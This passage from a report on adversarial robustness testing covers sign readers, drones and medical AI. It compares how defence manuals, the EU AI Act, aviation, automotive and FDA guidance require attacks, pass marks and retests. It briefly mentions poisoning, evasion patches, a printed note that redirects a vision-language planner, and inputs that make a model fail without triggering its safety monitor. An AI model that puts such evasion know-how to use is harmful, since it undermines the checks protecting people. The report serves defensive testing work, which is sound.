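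Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen and what the errors lead to. Suppose robust training lowers a sign reader's accuracy on ordinary signs from 99% to 97% but raises it on attacked signs from 20% to 60%. The new version makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 1 sign in 21 has been attacked. Attacks that frequent seem unlikely, so robust training looks like the worse choice if we count errors without considering their consequences.

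But a tracker can correct many scattered errors, while an effective sticker may make the car misread a sign in frame after frame. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary errors leads to a missed stop, and 1 in 5 errors caused by an attack does. Robust training would then prevent more missed stops than it causes if attackers have altered more than about 1 sign in 4,000.

Nobody knows how often attacks occur, and the rate could change within days. The acceptance criterion should therefore set one limit for ordinary driving and another for driving under attack, so that developers cannot meet one by making the other worse. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy, cost, safety and other affected properties before and after any change meant to improve robustness.

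### When a result expires

A system can become less safe without changing, because attackers learn. In a synthesis of nine sources, Talluri lists eight assumptions that researchers in this field rely on but have not tested. Talluri ranks one as the most consequential, that performance against a fixed set of attacks represents safety. If it is false, every robustness ranking is valid only until someone finds a better attack. The second is that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness.

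The ranking is one researcher's judgement, and the experiments use only small CIFAR-10 images. But there is good independent evidence against the first assumption. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* shows that standard attacks had greatly overestimated the robustness of defences that use dummy labels. The models were no weaker than before, but their published scores were no longer good evidence of robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that tests with fixed attacks or little computing power can make building a robust defence look "deceptively easy". Talluri's own software chooses from a library of more than 50 attacks, which someone will have to keep up to date.

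Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, changes in deployment, new attack methods and changes to protective measures. Their list does not mention sensors or compression, but both can affect an attack, as the lidar tests and the effect of rounding on a model's scores suggest. For the sign reader, the triggers might be:

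| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | It may have new weaknesses | A new search for attacks, and any mathematical proofs |
| Compressed model or new computer | Rounding shifts the model's scores | Attacks designed on both the original and compressed models, run on the new hardware |
| New camera or lidar | The same object produces different data, and the sensor may be easier to attack | Physical tests, including attacks on the sensor |
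| New kind of attack | The testers never tried it | That attack, adapted to this system |
| New country, use or opponent | The signs, the light and the attackers differ | The threat model first, then every test it affects |
| Changed tracker, map or emergency brake | It may no longer correct the same errors | Tests of the whole car |
| Update to a supplier's model or software | The car's behaviour may change without the company's knowledge | A comparison of the two versions, then the affected tests |
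| Attack or unexplained failure on the road | The earlier tests may have missed a weakness | The incident itself, then similar attacks |

The team designed the old stickers for the previous model, so reusing them after retraining is only a transfer attack, and their failure doesn't show that the new model is robust. They still make a good quick check, because if more of them work than before, something has gone wrong. Even if fewer work, the team still has to search for new ones.

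One practitioner told Owotogbe and colleagues that repeating everything after every small change would be wasteful. They suggest matching the retest to the size of the change and the risk. For example, adding 10,000 training pictures requires an adversarial test, but changing a dashboard font does not. Retests at planned intervals catch what the triggers miss, such as an attack nobody at the company has read about.

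The company also needs to decide in advance who can take the cars off the road when a result expires. That person might pause the service, restrict it to roads where the map is reliable, or restore an earlier version of the model. Restoring an earlier version helps only if it resists the new attack, which someone has to test.

### Support for auditing requirements

Owotogbe and colleagues based their recommendations on a literature review and a survey. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit. In July and August 2026 they had 128 practitioners rate each requirement from 1 to 5. Practitioners agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. Support was lowest, at 71.9%, for giving priority to the people most exposed to failures, and highest, at 88.3%, for using audit tools that work with the system's existing infrastructure. Support for reassessment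 after changes was 83.6%.

Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services supplied by other companies. It came too late for anyone to rate it.

The survey measured support for the requirements, not whether audits that follow them work better. Practitioners could agree on a requirement that doesn't help auditors find weaknesses, and few people would object to sensible-sounding advice about robustness. Many respondents also had little experience. About 40% had spent less than a year assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had spent one to three years. Of the 1,720 people invited, 143 replied, so the sample may over-represent those already interested in the subject.

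Owotogbe and colleagues propose having several auditors assess the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing their choice of tests and their conclusions. If the organisers also planted a few known weaknesses in the system, they could count how many each auditor found.

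## What current readiness frameworks and rules require

Practitioners broadly agree on what a robustness audit should contain, but a company with a prototype also needs to know what existing documents recommend or require. Some are proposals from researchers, some are official advice, and a few are binding on the people who build or test a system. For each document, an assessor can check whether anyone has to attack the system, at what stage, and whether the target is one component or the whole machine. The assessor also needs to know which attacker to imitate, what result counts as a pass, and when to repeat the test.

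### Readiness scales for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's scale for software that learns from data. The adapted scale runs from level 0 (first ideas) to level 9 (deployment). Reviewers decide at each level whether the work may continue, and a system is only as ready as its least mature part. The level numbers do not match NASA's. Developers should have prototype-quality code by level 3, and engineers turn the technology into a product at level 6.

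Adversarial examples first appear at level 6, in a list of extra data that developers should collect. They test "local robustness", meaning whether small changes to an input change the model's answer. The list also includes inputs altered in ways that should not affect their meaning, and data from new sources. But the review at the end of level 6 concentrates on code quality, product requirements, data pipelines, ethics and legal compliance. Reviewers could therefore approve a sign reader that failed on nearly every adversarial example, unless a product requirement covered attacks.

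At level 7, engineers connect the model to other software and test it in critical situations. They also compare successive versions on a fixed "golden dataset" and check the data pipeline for errors. Lavin and colleagues do not ask for adversarial attacks at this level, though engineers could easily add them to these tests.

After any change, a deployed component must go back to "Level 7 (integrations stage) or earlier". A retrained sign reader that returned only to level 7 would repeat the integration tests but skip the adversarial check at level 6. A company that uses this scale should therefore send every retrained model back to level 6, which the rule allows.

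Browne and Bailey judge military AI by five criteria: the justified confidence described earlier, alignment with commanders' intentions, governance, data quality, and the readiness of its users. A system must reach a minimum standard on each, so excellent training data could not make up for poor testing.

They place stress tests and red-teaming under justified confidence. For a self-driving vehicle, they suggest trials in as many environments and adversarial conditions as feasible, and expect the vehicle to handle these "to the required standard". They leave the people who decide whether to field the system to set that standard. Because they ask only for as much testing as is feasible, a poorly funded programme could do very little and still claim to have followed the advice.

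Browne and Bailey treat poisoned data as a data problem, separate from red-teaming. As a result, two groups of assessors could each examine only part of a single backdoor attack. The group checking the data might never see the trigger, and the red team might not know which data to suspect, so the two groups need to share what they find.

### American rules for operational tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the American military acquires. It covers operational tests, which show whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests, which examine whether it can survive enemy action. The duty to attack the AI depends on which part of the manual applies:

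- Tests of the model alone "may include" its performance under adversarial attack.
- Tests of the model inside the complete system "must include" the consequences of errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities.
- Live-fire tests must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction.

Testers of a drone that finds enemy trucks with a camera could examine its detector without using adversarial pictures. They would then have to find out how a weakness in the detector would affect the mission, but they could do this by deleting detections in a simulator, without attempting any deception. Only the live-fire rules clearly require them to try to deceive the system. The manual calls for testing throughout a system's life, but does not specify that these attempts must happen at the prototype stage.

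The glossary makes one of the live-fire duties unclear by defining extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which describes ordinary data analysis rather than copying a model. The context makes the intended meaning fairly obvious, but a contractor could satisfy the literal definition without trying to steal the model.

Other provisions in the manual would help a red team. Test organisations must have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and they help programme managers write contracts that give access to the model's trained parameters. This makes a white-box test possible, though the manual does not require one or describe an attacker. Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This prevents developers from tuning the model to the test, but testing on unseen pictures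 of ordinary trucks does not show whether the model would recognise a disguised one.

Each programme's requirements specify the performance figures that the model must reach, and the manual itself contains no numerical pass mark. Programme managers must decide which events after fielding will trigger new tests, and planners must list the measures that need re-evaluation as sensors, data and threats change.

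The manual's largest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense intends to add them once test procedures mature. Until then, its rules do not cover a robot whose planner is a generative vision-language model, even though a printed note can redirect such a planner. Testers have less experience with these models, which makes the delay understandable but is also a reason to test the models more before use.

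### A cyber manual that starts with prototypes

A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), applies much earlier in development. It took effect in February 2026 and covers all of the department's systems, from research, prototypes and experiments onward. Contracts must provide for repeated cyber tests, including tests on prototypes, before the government accepts a product. The testers must be independent of the developers.

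It also comes closest to requiring a threat model. Planners use current intelligence about an enemy's capabilities, tactics and motives, and the tests must account for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions. Testers also assess what happens when someone exploits several weaknesses at once.

Planners may not leave a component out of the test because they know it will fail, and the test team may not change the plan for that reason. For example, a manager who has heard that a drone's software is easy to break into cannot drop the software from the test. After the test, the team recommends accepting the product or returning it to the developer, and the programme manager decides.

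Software releases, new components, changes to suppliers, newly discovered weaknesses, new methods of attack and changes to the mission all call for a new assessment. When developers fix a weakness, testers must verify the fix and make sure that it has not created another weakness.

The manual, however, concerns attacks through cyberspace. Its table of things to examine includes AI, for which planners should consider poisoned training data or parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. The entry does not name evasion. Putting a patch on a truck requires no access to a computer, so a cyber team may reasonably regard testing for it as a job for the people testing the AI. Under the operational-test manual, those people "may" test the model against attacks but do not have to. Both teams could therefore follow their rules, and the drone could still leave the prototype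 stage without anyone having tested it against a patch.

### What the Pentagon advises its testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers technical advice for tests during development and explains why ordinary test plans miss attacks. Test engineers usually measure performance at selected points and estimate what happens between them. If a detector finds 90% of trucks at 100 metres and 80% at 200 metres, they might expect about 85% at 150 metres. This works when performance changes smoothly, but a learned model's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input.

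The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A conventional test plan may be enough to measure the average. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends red-teaming in which each result guides the next attempt, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". Software can automate this search, but the available tools require a simulator that the department has approved for the purpose.

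The guidebook says that testers "should create adversarial examples" during testing and development, but its advice on planning is less definite, listing adversarial testing among several approaches that planners could include once detailed design begins. It also recommends a threat model of the whole system, while warning that making one takes considerable money and expertise. It leaves cyber risks specific to AI to a later publication.

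Department of Defense guidance connects adversarial tests to formal readiness assessments, which are mandatory for major defence programmes. If only AI can do the job, the AI model counts as a critical technology, so assessors have to examine its maturity. The guidance lists brittleness, meaning sharp changes in output after small changes in input, among the risks that tests can explore at this stage. An assessor who wants adversarial results for a prototype can therefore cite this guidance, but it does not make those results a condition of passing.

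Much of the guidebook's advice on robustness concerns runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from the model to a simpler backup, as some robots' safety filters do. Testers should check that the monitor detects unreliable answers and switches in time, and that the backup can perform the task. They also need to attack the model and monitor together, because an input that causes the model to fail may not trigger the monitor.

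The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is also advisory and states that it "is not a directive". It warns that small, clever changes to an input can easily deceive machine-learning components, and that an autonomous system may have no operator to notice that something looks wrong. Adversarial testing is one of 13 methods it recommends for such weaknesses. It also says that few proven techniques exist for testing whether a system can diagnose and limit these problems itself.

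The 2023 directive, which the guidebook quotes, sets firmer rules for autonomous weapons. Testers must confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Quick reprogramming would matter if an enemy found a way to fool the AI, such as laying tyres on aircraft. After a change to the weapon, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. The military must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require new tests of its resistance to interference.

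Senior officials review each autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, they must verify that the test plans cover realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They must therefore consider deliberate attack before development begins, which few of the other documents require. But a weapon that is "robust according to design requirements" only has to withstand the conditions those requirements cover. If they cover rain and dust but not decoys, a weapon that decoys can fool could still pass.

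### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

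The article requires resilience but does not prescribe a test. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using measures and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the act does not specify numerical values. A provider could test against a vandal or a specialist with a stolen model, and would have to justify the choice as appropriate to the risk. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies.

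A technical standard could make these duties more specific. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on one for the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without one, each provider has to work out what "appropriate" means and persuade an assessor or regulator.

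Late standards were a main reason for delaying the duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to sensitive uses listed in the act, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in regulated products. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but they can sell such systems without meeting Article 15 until the relevant date.

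The act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. As adopted in 2024, it leaves cars and aircraft to their own EU laws, though the European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 may therefore influence a future standard for systems that read road signs in cars, but it does not directly require manufacturers to test them.

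### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants should identify security risks from machine learning that could affect safety, choose protections, and verify that these reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For a collision-avoidance network, this could mean testing what happens when someone sends a false position for another aircraft. The guidance is not binding, but EASA opened a consultation on formal rules for AI in November 2025.

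Automotive standards address adversarial robustness in separate documents. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a sign in low sun, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronics. It describes a method for rating attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment they require, which closely matches a threat model, but it does not prescribe tests for adversarial inputs. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification on AI, addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. Putting a sticker on a stop sign to fool a camera is a deliberate attack that works through an inadequate output, so a manufacturer needs to assign this problem explicitly to one of its teams.

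In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists data poisoning, model theft and evasion among the threats that makers of medical AI should consider, and recommends security testing. The guidance is advisory, but since 2023 US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit plans for dealing with security weaknesses. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that the manufacturer can update a model without a new application each time. For a device that reads scans, this plan should include testing the model against attacks again after retraining, because otherwise a retrained model could reach hospitals after being tested only for accuracy on ordinary scans.

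### The documents compared

| Document | Are attacks required? | Stage | Part tested | Attacker | Pass mark | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavin and colleagues | Recommended | Level 6, building the product | Model | Not described | None | Changes return to level 7 or earlier |
| Browne and Bailey | Recommended | Before fielding | System and its users | Not described | Left to decision-makers | Continuous monitoring |
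| Operational-test manual, Department of Defense | Optional for the model, required in live-fire tests | Throughout the system's life | Both | Not described | Set by each programme | After events the programme chooses |
| Cyber manual, Department of War | Required for cyber attacks | From research and prototypes onward | Both | Based on current intelligence | Set by each programme | After listed changes, including new attacks |
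| AI guidebook, Department of Defense | Recommended | Throughout development | Both | A threat model for the system | Depends on the mission | After changes or a drop in performance |
| Autonomous-weapons directive | Test plans must consider them | Before development and before fielding | Both | Enemies and unauthorised parties | The weapon's design requirements | After relevant changes |
| EU AI Act | Resilience and testing required, method left open | Before sale | System | Unauthorised third parties | Chosen by the provider in advance | After a substantial modification |
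| EASA guidance | Protections should be verified | Before approval | Both | Found through risk assessment | An "acceptable" risk | When the design changes |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security tests, none specific to AI | Throughout development | Vehicle electronics | Rated by effort and opportunity | A risk the company accepts | After changes or new weaknesses |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended | Before sale | Device | Listed threats to AI | None | After changes, partly under an agreed plan |

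The documents are strongest on retesting. Nearly all of them note that an old result may not apply to a changed system, and the cyber manual also covers changes in attackers' methods. They are weaker on prototypes. The firmest requirements to attack the AI apply to live-fire tests, while requirements for earlier stages mostly concern computer intrusions or test plans.

Few of the documents describe an attacker in enough detail for two teams to run the same test, which makes the missing pass marks a bigger problem. Suppose patches hide a truck from a drone in 30% of trials. No document in the table specifies whether that is a failure, or whether the testers should have had access to the model, a month to work and a professional printer. An assessor has to get the answer from the programme's own requirements, which may not mention patches.

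### Who should set the pass mark

There are good reasons to leave the number to each sector. The Department of Defense gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, the developers will accept more false alarms, perhaps until the device is useless. A detector that takes one sample a minute takes 1,440 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would mean about one false alarm a week, and a rate of 0.5% about seven a day. A general AI law could not sensibly set a limit on how many false alarms a crew can tolerate, let alone apply the same limit to a cancer scan.

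A numerical threshold in a general law would also become outdated. The tests of image classifiers showed that a threshold means little unless the rule also specifies the attack. Once it does, developers can prepare for that attack while real attackers use something newer. Legislators would struggle to keep up, whereas a standards committee or a military programme can change its tests more easily.

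The objection to leaving thresholds open is that no one may ever set a demanding one. The EU act leaves thresholds to the provider, the car standard lets the company judge which risks are acceptable, and the American manuals rely on each programme's requirements. A developer who knows that patches hide a truck in 30% of trials could propose a limit of 35%. Manufacturers also sit on many standards committees, where they have expertise that regulators need but a reason to prefer easy tests. If every company chooses its own limit and the attacker it tests against, buyers cannot compare two products that are both sold as resilient.

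Aviation has a strict numerical limit for failures that would destroy an airliner, which authorities expect to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of parts and the chance that several fail together. They have no such rate for deliberate attacks, because an enemy may attack every flight or none. A limit for attacks would have to assume that an attack takes place, as the sign reader's limit on missed stops does.

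General rules should require a numerical threshold, and each sector should choose its value. Before testing, developers should have to state the type of attacker, the effort allowed and the worst acceptable result, and someone who does not profit from a pass should approve all three. The EU act already requires thresholds to be set in advance, but it does not require independent approval in every case. The simplest improvement to the American operational-test manual would be to change "may include" to "must include" for models whose errors could injure someone, and to apply that requirement from the prototype stage. A digital attack on a detector costs little compared with a field trial, and the programme could use the results to decide which weaknesses to look for in the trial.
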